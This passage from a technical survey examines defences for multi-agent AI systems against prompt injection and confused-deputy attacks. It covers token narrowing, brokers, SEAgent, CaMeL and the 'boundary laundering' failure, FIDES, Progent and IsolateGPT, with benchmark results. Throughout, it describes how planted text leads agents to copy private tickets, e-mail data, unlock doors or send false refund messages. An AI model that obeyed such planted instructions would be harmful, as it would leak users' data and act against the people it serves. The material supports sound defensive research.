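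A transaction token narrows authority once, when a request enters the system. If the token for Ana's summary includes the number of ticket 2, the ticket system can refuse a request for ticket 1, whichever agent makes it. This suits software that makes predictable requests, but it suits an agent less well because the agent may decide which tickets it needs only during the task.

Tulshibagwale and colleagues also allow an internal service to start a transaction without a current outside request, for example in a scheduled job. The service can use information it has to choose the user it acts for. The overnight accounts agent could therefore request a token for Ana because the ticket system records that she approved Ben's role. The token would be valid even though planted text had caused the approval.

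Chains that cross company boundaries need a further step. *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman et al., 2026) describes a procedure in which an agent at company A exchanges its token for a signed grant addressed to company B's authorisation server, then presents the grant there to receive a token for B's service. B's server must already trust A's signing keys. A's server may add, remove or change entries in the grant, so B learns only what A chooses to pass on about the chain.

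This draft is closer to completion, and by August 2026 it was waiting for the IETF's editors to publish it as a standard. Its publication history lists implementations from Okta, Auth0 and the open-source login server Keycloak, and Ping Identity has versions based on its existing features.

Work specifically on agents is at an earlier stage. According to IETF minutes (2026), George Fletcher, a co-author of the transaction token draft, used Anthropic's Claude to count recent proposals on agents and delegation, and it found 32 in six months. Several address gaps in token exchange. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the `act` entry captures only each actor's identity. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six ways to record a chain so that the receiver can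 validate it. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes optional receipts for earlier hand-offs, which could expose a splice. These are individual proposals, and the IETF may adopt none of them.

### Tokens that any holder can narrow

With token exchange, an agent has to ask a server for a narrower token. Macaroons, introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow the token directly. A macaroon is a bearer token with a list of restrictions, called caveats. Tallam describes it as the closest ancestor of the architecture that applies the intersection rule. A macaroon's security depends on a function H that turns a key and a piece of text into a short code. The code is easy to compute with the key, but nobody can feasibly work out the key from the code.

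Suppose the ticket system has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for Ana. The successive signatures are:

S₀ = H(K, "for Ana")

S₁ = H(S₀, "only ticket 2")

S₂ = H(S₁, "only reading")

S₃ = H(S₂, "only until 10:15")

Each signature is the key for computing the next. The ticket system gives the triage agent the text "for Ana" and S₀. The triage agent adds two restrictions by computing S₁ and then S₂. It sends the records agent the three pieces of text and S₂, but not S₀ or S₁. The records agent can add a time limit because it needs only S₂ to compute S₃.

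Suppose the records agent wants to update ticket 2. It could delete "only reading" and present S₂ with the remaining text, but the ticket system would compute S₁ from K and that text and find that it doesn't match S₂. The agent would need to supply S₁, but getting S₁ from S₂ requires reversing H, and computing it from the beginning requires K. Changing "only reading" to "reading and updating" fails for the same reason.

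The records agent cannot gain access by adding text either, because the ticket system requires every restriction to hold. If the agent adds "only ticket 1" to a token already limited to ticket 2, the token no longer works for any ticket.

The signatures do not limit the agent that did the narrowing. The triage agent received S₀, and if it kept the signature, Ben's text could lead it to pass S₀ to the records agent. The software around the triage agent can prevent this by adding the restrictions and deleting S₀ and S₁ before the model opens ticket 2.

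Macaroons also require the checker to know K, and anyone who knows K can create new tokens. Biscuit, a later design, avoids this by using public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can make. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which includes a fresh public key, and the matching private key travels with the token. To add a restriction, a holder puts it in a new block with another fresh public key, signs the block with the private key that came with the token, and replaces that private key with the one matching the new public key. The next holder cannot remove the last block, because the shortened token would need the earlier private key, which that holder never received. A service needs only the issuer's public key to check the whole token.

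### The broker test

Dantuluri and Sundi combined several of these ideas in a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. Each agent has a workload identity, which the platform issues to a running program so that it can prove which program it is. At every hand-off, the broker issues a new, narrower token that expires soon and works only for the receiving agent's workload identity. Only that agent can pass the authority on. Every tool call also goes through the broker, which serves as a policy enforcement point, a component outside the language model that allows or refuses each action.

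The broker blocked the four attacks that had succeeded against the baseline. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design:

- forging a token, either from scratch or with a guessed secret
- removing a restriction, widening one, or inserting a malformed one
- replaying a stolen token, or changing it to work for a different holder
- asking for a wider scope during an exchange, or delegating a token that belongs to another agent
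- using an expired token, or one derived from a revoked token

In a separate test, the broker accepted none of 200,000 random and altered tokens. This test is useful for finding programming mistakes, such as a path that skips the signature check, but it is weak evidence that the signatures are strong. A broker with 32-bit signatures, which are far too short for real use, would almost certainly have passed too, because 200,000 random guesses would have only about a 0.005% chance of producing a valid one.

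Dantuluri and Sundi also measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do in 2,000 randomly generated delegations. Their synthetic environment had 8,100 possible actions, each pairing a tool with a resource. With the broad bearer token, the sub-agent could perform all of them. With the broker, it could perform exactly the actions in its assigned task, an average of 1.5.

The average of 1.5 therefore reflects how small the generated tasks were. If Ana asked an agent to triage 500 tickets, and the task required reading and updating each one, the same broker would allow 1,000 actions. The more general result is that a sub-agent's reach depended on its task and did not grow with the environment. That is useful in a company with many systems, if somebody can describe the tasks narrowly.

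One further attack succeeded, as Dantuluri and Sundi expected: a stolen token worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. Binding a token to its holder is only as strong as the platform's method of identifying programs. An attacker who misleads an agent with planted text doesn't need to steal the identity, because the real agent makes the request with its own credentials. In that case, only the narrow scope of those credentials limits the damage.

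The paper's claim that the broker blocks confused-deputy attacks needs the same qualification. The broker does not check the intent behind a request, so it can stop an attack only when the injected request exceeds the delegated scope. The request in the test presumably exceeded it.

The broker added about 2.6 microseconds to each decision and 5.4 to each exchange, which is negligible compared with the time a language model takes to respond. But the test used abstract actions and no live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi had not connected the broker to any of the frameworks they studied. They also have a commercial interest in the result and have not released the code, so outsiders cannot repeat the test on the same software. Tallam's prototype, the closest parallel, also comes from a company's own researcher and has not been tested with live agents either.

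### Nine standards against eight requirements

Dantuluri and Sundi built the broker because they found that no existing standard met all eight of their requirements. They rated nine standards and designs, including OpenID Connect, which handles sign-in, and SPIFFE, which issues workload identities. A rating of "Part" means the standard meets a requirement partially or only with extra rules.

| Standard | Traces back to a person | Only narrows | Works only for its holder | Expires quickly | Keys change automatically | Revocation spreads promptly | Complete record | Decisions outside the model |
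|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenID Connect | Part | No | No | Yes | No | Part | Part | No |
| OAuth 2.1 | Part | Part | No | Yes | No | Part | Part | Yes |
| Token exchange | Yes | Part | No | Yes | No | No | Part | No |
| SPIFFE | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | No |
| Certificate-bound tokens | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| DPoP | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
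| Macaroons | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | No | Yes |
| Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | No | Part | Part | Yes |
| MCP authorisation | Part | No | Part | Yes | No | No | Part | Part |

No standard in the table fully supports both narrowing authority and tying a token to its holder. None fully provides prompt revocation or a complete record of actions. A system that needs all of these has to combine several standards.

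The ratings are the paper's own reading of the specifications, and some are debatable. Token exchange gets a "Yes" for tracing authority to a person's grant, but "Part" seems fairer because the server may leave out the actors, and a spliced chain would carry a valid signature. Macaroons and Biscuit get the same "Yes", although neither automatically records who added a restriction. The last column is also generous, because the paper notes that no standard forces a company to put the decision outside the model.

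### Revocation in a running chain

Suppose Ana cancels her request while the agents are working on it. Under RFC 8693, a token exchange happens once and does not closely link the new token to the old one. The authorisation server can refuse further exchanges after Ana cancels, but the records agent may already hold a valid token. The RFC lets each implementation decide whether cancelling a token also cancels those derived from it.

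Expiry times have the same weakness unless the server prevents each new token from outlasting the one exchanged for it. Suppose each token lasts 15 minutes, Ana's is valid from 10:00, and an agent makes each exchange at the last moment. The first token expires at 10:15, the second at 10:30 and the third at 10:45. If agents can also exchange a token for a fresh one of their own, the chain can continue indefinitely. The transaction token draft allows a new token to outlast the one presented for it, but calls for the server to consider whether the short lifetime is enough protection.

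Refresh tokens, which let a program renew its access without the user, can also undermine revocation. Chiradeep points out that an agent using one does not have to present the subject and actor tokens again, so it could keep renewing its access after Ana has withdrawn permission. Lombardo replied that servers typically should not issue refresh tokens in these exchanges. A server that does issue them could check at each renewal that Ana's permission still stands.

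Very short token lifetimes reduce the problem but add work. The token in one of Jones's examples lasts one minute, so an agent could use it for at most a minute after Ana cancelled. But an agent working for 20 minutes would need at least 20 such tokens. The ticket system could instead check each token with the authorisation server when it arrives, or look it up in a published list of cancelled tokens. Biscuit's independence from the issuer is a drawback here, because a service that checks tokens by itself doesn't detect cancellations.

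The broker handles revocation more directly, because every tool call passes through it. In a test with no agent running, it rejected a token derived from a revoked one. Rejecting the token does not stop the sub-agent. When a sub-agent outlives its supervisor, expiring tokens enforce the time limit that Reid and colleagues recommended, even if a shutdown signal is lost. This works only if the sub-agent has no standing credentials, because one with its own service account can keep working after its tokens expire. Revocation also cannot recall an e-mail the sub-agent has already sent.

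### Misuse within a narrow scope

The table applies each scheme to the two helpdesk cases and to theft. In the planted-instruction column, Ana has asked only for a summary of ticket 2. The last four rows assume that the software fixed the scope before the model read the ticket, that the agents have no other credentials, and that the ticket system makes every check the scheme allows.

| Scheme | Ben asks for ticket 1 | Planted text asks for ticket 1 to be copied into ticket 2 | A thief copies the token |
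|---|---|---|---|
| One broad service token for every agent | Ben receives it | Copied | Works for the thief |
| The same token, tied to its holder | Ben receives it | Copied | Refused |
| Token exchange with the scope "read tickets" | Refused | Ticket 1 read, update refused | Works until it expires |
| Rich request, macaroon or Biscuit for reading ticket 2 | Refused | Refused before ticket 1 is read | Allows reading of ticket 2 |
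| Transaction token that includes ticket 2's number | Refused | Refused before ticket 1 is read | Works inside the organisation until it expires |
| Broker with a token for reading ticket 2 | Refused | Refused before ticket 1 is read | Refused without the holder's identity |

The good results in the planted-instruction column depend on Ana's narrow request. If she wanted a reply that drew on past cases, as in the earlier example where an agent quoted ticket 1 to Ben, even the narrowest token would have to allow reading other tickets and updating ticket 2, and the copying could succeed under every scheme in the table.

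An even narrower token can also fail to prevent an attack. Suppose the mail agent's token allows exactly one e-mail, to Ben, about ticket 2. Ben's text could still lead the agent to tell him that the company has approved a refund. The token limits the recipient and the number of messages, but not the wording, which Ana left to the agent.

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes a remedy for actions like this one. The service that receives a request can demand new authorisation for that operation, even though the agent already has a valid token. The authorisation server then obtains any approval it needs, for example from Ana. She would have a good chance of stopping the false refund if the approval request included the text of the e-mail, but little chance if it mentioned only a message to Ben about ticket 2.

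## Tests of policies that follow instructions back to their source

Even if a token lets the agents update only ticket 2, it cannot show whether they closed the ticket because of Ana's request or because of planted text. Telling the two apart requires a record of which text prompted the call. Surapani and colleagues proposed a provenance graph to keep this record.

Researchers have built several defences that consider the text that prompted a call. Some trace a request's route through the agents or follow each piece of data, and one compares calls with a list of what the user's task needs. Most treat the user's own request as legitimate, so they don't replace the credential checks that stop Ben from requesting ticket 1 directly.

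### How SEAgent traces a request

SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues designed, runs outside the model and builds a graph of which agents and tools passed information to which others. In their example, a user asks an agent that handles text messages to read a new one. The message contains a request to have another agent, which manages the device's settings, uninstall Slack. SEAgent's rules add these connections as the request travels:

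| What happens | Connection added to the graph |
|---|---|
| The user asks the messaging agent to read the new message | User → messaging agent |
| The messaging agent calls the tool that reads messages | Messaging agent → reading tool |
| The tool returns the message, including the planted request | Reading tool → messaging agent |
| The messaging agent passes the request on | Messaging agent → settings agent |
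| The settings agent tries to uninstall Slack | Settings agent → uninstall tool |

SEAgent checks the graph before the uninstall tool runs and blocks the call. A credential check would have allowed it, because the settings agent is meant to change settings and the user may remove any app.

To distinguish this path from a harmless one, SEAgent relies on labels. Each tool has five, which record what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes something, how much harm it could do, whether its output may contain unverified text, and whether that output is personal. An agent is either "trusted" or, if it comes from an unverified source, "unfiltered". A policy then combines a path with a condition on the labels along it. This is the policy for confused deputies:

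```
Goal deny
Path agent:$A -> * -> tool:$B
Rule A.integrity=="UNFILTERED" AND (B.sensitivity!="LOW")
```

One policy blocks a call when the path to a tool that could do real harm starts from an unverified agent, whatever lies between them. A similar policy covers unverified text from outside sources, and is presumably the one meant to catch the text message. Of the remaining two, one covers text planted in document stores and the other covers e-mails sent after an agent has read sensitive personal data.

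SEAgent checks its policies from most to least specific and applies the first one whose path and condition both match. That policy can allow the call, block it or refer it to the user. If no policy matches, the call goes ahead.

SEAgent clears the graph and the agents' working memory after each request. If the graph persisted, a web search for one request would make an innocent request for a photo in the next round look like an attack. Clearing only the graph would let a web page plant an instruction for the next request, and SEAgent would have no record of its source. When a later request depends on earlier results, a separate language model picks the relevant entries from a stored history, and SEAgent adds the source of each entry to the new graph.

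Text that passes through a shared store loses more of its history. In the earlier example of overnight approvals, the accounts agent would read the word "approved" from the ticket system in a separate round. The graph for that round would not include the triage agent or Ben's planted text, so the outcome would depend on how someone had labelled the tool that reads tickets.

### What SEAgent's tests cover

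Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two collections of planted-instruction attacks. On AgentDojo, which simulates e-mail and banking systems, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time without a defence and never with SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on an extended version of InjecAgent, which has 80 tools. Both collections test a single agent.

The researchers tested SEAgent on one confused-deputy attack, in which a search agent asks a smart-lock agent to open the front door. They labelled the search agent unfiltered and the unlocking tool highly sensitive. The path matched the policy above, so SEAgent blocked the call. They used a case study because they found no large benchmark for such attacks. The search agent in this test was dishonest. The researchers had also shown that an honest search agent can pass on an instruction from a search result, but they do not report testing SEAgent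 on that version.

The difference may matter because SEAgent's published algorithm compares a policy only with paths that have the same number of nodes. The policy above has three nodes, and so does the path in the door case: the search agent, the lock agent and the unlocking tool. But the suspicious path in the text-message example has four, from the reading tool through two agents to the uninstall tool. If the software follows the algorithm literally, the published policies would miss it.

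Ji and colleagues write that the star covers indirect paths, so the software probably lets it stand for several nodes. Their attack tests cannot confirm this because they use a single agent, and the shortest path from one tool to another then always has three nodes. A test with two honest agents and one planted message would show whether the star can stand for several nodes.

SEAgent also allows, by default, any call that its policies do not cover, so its protection depends on how tools are labeled. Ji and colleagues had a language model label InjecAgent's tools and compared its labels with human ones. Agreement was high overall, with a Cohen's κ of 0.95 (κ corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is a perfect match). It was lowest for sensitivity, at 0.77. The model rated a tool that opens web pages as low in sensitivity, while people rated it moderate. SEAgent's policy on outside text does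 not apply to low-sensitivity tools, so with the model's label it would have let planted text make the agent open a phishing page. The researchers therefore recommend that people review the labels, and they used the human labels in the test.

Labels can also be too strict. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks in API-Bank, a benchmark of ordinary work, because an agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would unblock both tasks, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let through instructions an attacker had planted there. The helpdesk has the same problem with tickets. Ana's request to read ticket 2 and close it if Ben seems satisfied follows the same path as Ben's planted request to close it, so a policy that blocks Ben's request also blocks Ana's.

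On most API-Bank tasks, an agent did about as well with SEAgent as without it. With SEAgent's memory component switched on, average correctness fell from 73.0% to 68.3%, a drop Ji and colleagues call modest. Most of the drop came from tasks that needed two tools, where correctness fell from 74.4% to 50.0%.

The researchers also ran groups of nine and five agents on travel and mortgage tasks. SEAgent's groups met slightly more of their goals in travel and clearly more in mortgages (63.1% against 52.5%), and used about a third fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. The benchmark's simulated tools had too little detail to label, so they ran these tests without labels or policies. The tests therefore did not measure how often SEAgent would block legitimate work between agents. I expect most false alarms to occur in that work, since cooperating agents constantly pass outside text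 to one another.

SEAgent's policies can refer to agents, tools and databases but not to users, so they cannot take a user's permissions into account. If Ben asks for ticket 1 and every agent involved is trusted, the call goes ahead unless the ticket system refuses it. SEAgent does keep each user's history separate, so Ben cannot influence Ana's session through his own.

### Fixing the plan before reading outside text

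In CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, the model that plans the work sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the task. A separate model without tools handles outside text, for example by summarising a web page. Because the program exists before any agent opens ticket 2, Ben's text cannot add a step to it. The software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from and can apply policies to each tool call.

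Ji and colleagues claim to have bypassed CaMeL without adding a step to the agent's plan. In their example, a homeowner asks an agent to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly plans to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker has added a different ID to the message, so the agent grants access to the attacker.

CaMeL's fixed plan does not cover this attack, but its policies are meant to. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by CaMeL designer Ilia Shumailov, explains that the policies exist for attacks that change data within a valid plan. A policy might stop an agent from e-mailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it. Ji and colleagues mention no policy in their test, so they seem to have defeated CaMeL only without its policies. Still, a policy for this case is hard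 to write because the homeowner himself told the agent to take the ID from the message. SEAgent could block the attack if the message tool's labels matched its policy on outside text, but it would then block the daughter too.

### When every agent is secure and the group is not

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected an orchestrator, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends notifications, and ran CaMeL separately on each. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One database entry contained an instruction to e-mail the data to an outside address.

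The database agent and the orchestrator treated that entry as data, and their programs did not change. But the orchestrator's program put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added an e-mail to the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next.

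They also prove that this can happen in almost any group of this kind. Suppose one agent has a tool that returns untrusted text. If the agent has a sub-agent, some user request will lead it to call the tool and put the result in its instructions to the sub-agent. If it has only a supervisor, the supervisor can call it once, receive the untrusted text, and include that text in a second request. Either way, untrusted text shapes an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can make such sequences of calls, which ordinary agents can. It shows only that each such group has at least one risky request.

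The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so agents must pass that output as a variable, which the receiving agent's planning model never reads. At the helpdesk, the triage agent could tell the records agent to "add the attached summary to ticket 2", with the summary attached as a variable. Ben's text might corrupt the summary, but the records agent would not treat it as a request.

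To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in each arrangement, and the table shows how many succeeded.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
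| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement came from running CaMeL on each agent. Only about nine of the 4,745 attacks got past it, all by boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped those too. Attacks written specifically to cross between agents might succeed more often than these general-purpose ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues similarly warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score without a defence may only reflect the attacks in the benchmark.

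On 112 industrial maintenance tasks that an orchestrator shares among four specialists, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the agent committed to a plan too early. If a database result shows that the task needs an extra step, an ordinary agent can add it, but a CaMeL agent can take it only if the original program allowed for it.

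Multi-CaMeL also has gaps. Outside text can still determine which branch of a plan an agent follows. If Ana asks her agents to escalate ticket 2 when it is urgent, Ben can make it sound urgent. The software also inherits a flaw from CaMeL, whose tracking can leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it. The guarantee covers only groups in which each agent has one supervisor, not agents that message each other freely or share a memory, which Peters-Gill and colleagues leave to future work.

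### Labels that record who may read the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that does not require the whole plan in advance. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label can list the people who may read it. When an agent combines several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any of them is, and only people on every list may read it.

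Suppose that only Ana may read ticket 1, while Ana and Ben may both read ticket 2. Text that draws on both tickets has the readers

{Ana} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana}

A policy can therefore block an agent from writing that text into ticket 2, where Ben would see it. This stops copying caused by a planted instruction, even if the agents' token allows both reading ticket 1 and writing to ticket 2. It also stops an agent working on an honest request from accidentally quoting ticket 1 in a reply to Ben.

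Applied crudely, the rule would stop an agent that had read ticket 1 from writing anything that Ben might see, even text unrelated to the ticket. FIDES avoids some of this by storing such data in variables that the planning model does not see. When the planning model needs a fact from a variable, a separate model without tools extracts it in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no, which leaves little room for a planted instruction.

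With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack. Without them, practical attacks succeeded, so the labels give no protection until someone writes rules that use them. Costa and colleagues report that, with policies on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, a reasoning model. The benchmark tested a single agent. In a group of agents, the labels would have to travel with the data, as they do in multi-CaMeL, because a message that arrived without them would look like a trusted request.

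### Limiting calls to what the task needs

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) limits an agent's actions without tracing data. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model turns the user's request into rules that list the permitted tool calls. Software then blocks any call that matches no rule, whereas SEAgent allows such calls by default. If Ana asks for a summary of ticket 2, the rules might allow reading ticket 2 and nothing else.

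Some tasks need more than the request reveals. In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an e-mail from Alice says. The e-mail asks it to summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack, so the agent needs permissions that nobody could have listed in advance. Progent lets the model propose a new list after each tool result. If P is the old policy, P′ the proposed one and A(P) the set of calls that P allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only if

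A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Without approval, the new policy may not allow any call that the old one refused. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the two policies, so planted text cannot change how they are compared. In the example, another e-mail asks the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this fools the model into proposing a policy that lets it send e-mail, the solver detects the expansion and the approver can refuse it.

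On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a second benchmark, 70.3% succeeded without Progent and 3.9% with it. In these tests it automatically approved every expansion of its initial list, to imitate a careless user. With the initial list alone, the AgentDojo rate was 2.5%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed.

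Shi and colleagues also tested Progent on a coordinator and six specialist agents built with the AutoGen framework. A single policy for the whole group stopped more than 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. One policy suited this test because every agent worked for the same user. It would suit the helpdesk less well if Ben's and Ana's requests reached the same agents. Shi and colleagues suggest separate policies for agents with different users or permissions, but did not use them in this test.

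Like a narrow token, Progent cannot help when the task needs the harmful action, such as a reply to Ben whose wording his own text has influenced. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that Progent depends on the quality of its policies, and that planted text might loosen them during an update. The second objection seems to concern a version without the solver. With the solver, the policy can widen only with approval, so protection against such loosening depends on whoever approves expansions.

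### Results from outside the design teams

Independent results are less encouraging. *INFUSE* (2026) tested Progent and a CaMeL-style control on agents that act through a shell, a text interface for running commands. It tested each of five models with each defence on 200 combinations of attack and task. In nine of the ten comparisons, the uncertainty range for successful attacks overlapped with that of the undefended agent. Progent also cut useful work by 64% to 75% on three of the four models measured.

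These tests used the benchmark's own adaptations of the two defences, and *INFUSE* limits its conclusions to them. Part of the result may be due to testing in a shell, a single tool that can do almost anything. A rule about tool names can do little to separate harmful uses of a shell from harmless ones, and a rule about commands has to anticipate every way of writing a harmful command. The file-finding tool that Lupinacci and colleagues exploited had the same weakness. Progent's good results came from benchmarks whose tools each do one narrow job.

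Attacks adapted to a defence test it harder than a fixed benchmark does. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks have raised success rates above 90% against defences that rely on the model to recognise planted text. Against the paper's own defence, which checks actions outside the model, the success rate was 4.2% before the attacks adapted and 2.6% after. These results are preliminary, come from three runs and have not been peer reviewed, and the paper leaves CaMeL to future work. It also cites AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, on which Progent and CaMeL blocked too much legitimate work.

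Shi and colleagues ran the test closest to ordinary use. They combined Progent with LangChain, OpenAI's agent toolkit and the coding agent OpenHands, and attacks succeeded about 1% of the time. The software was real, but the mailboxes and bank accounts were simulated. Results from companies that use these defences in live work would show how often staff switch them off.

### Human approval

All these defences leave some cases that software cannot decide, and most designs pass them to a person. When a person reviewed the initial list and every expansion, no attacks succeeded against Progent on AgentDojo. Human approval works well when the proposed action has little to do with the request, as with the share purchase that followed a request for news.

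Asking the user for approval works less well when outside text legitimately determines the next step. A user who told an agent to follow Alice's e-mail expects unfamiliar requests and may approve the wrong one. In the front-door case, the homeowner expects to approve an ID, so only a prompt that shows whose ID it is would help him.

Frequent requests also tire people out, as Surapani and colleagues warned, but measurements of this among people who supervise agents are hard to find. The closest figure is from Shi and colleagues, who found that only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. They did not measure how well people make those decisions. If a helpdesk handled 500 tickets a day with four policy updates each, 6% would mean 120 approvals a day, and a single planted request would be easy to miss.

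When SEAgent refers a call to the user, the user can choose to always allow the same pattern, much like the "remember my approval" setting. This adds a policy that takes priority over the general ones. If Ana chose this option after her agents read a ticket and then updated one, Ben's planted text could later trigger the same sequence of calls without anyone seeing a prompt. An approval that expired at the end of the task would be safer.

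When no one is available to approve new permissions, an operator can set Progent to refuse them all. This gave the best security of its fully automatic settings, but an agent then cannot finish a task like the one in Alice's e-mail, which requires a new permission.

### Separate teams

Splitting agents into teams helps only if the teams are separate, and specialised agents under one orchestrator provide little separation by themselves. When Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, the average success rate on ordinary tasks was 71.7%, compared with 71.0% for a single agent. But the orchestrator could still call every specialist, and more than a third of attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded.

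IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, separates tools more strictly by giving each one its own compartment and language model. A central hub plans the work and assigns it. If a compartment tries to use a tool outside the plan, IsolateGPT treats the attempt as a possible attack. In tests by Ji and colleagues, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.14% to 0.82%.

In the same tests, IsolateGPT got 37.3% of the API-Bank tasks that needed two tools right, compared with 79.3% for an agent without a defence. It wrongly flagged 18.3% of these tasks as attacks and took about three times as long. Ji and colleagues were comparing it with their own design, so an independent test might show a smaller loss, but some loss is likely wherever tools have to work together.

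Separation also failed when the hub read planted text. When attackers planted instructions in a document store that the hub consulted, 43% to 55% of attacks succeeded, depending on the type of harm, compared with 3% to 6% when the text reached only a compartment. An operator who splits agents into teams therefore has to keep outside text away from the agent that assigns work, or pass it on only in a form that the agent cannot mistake for a request.
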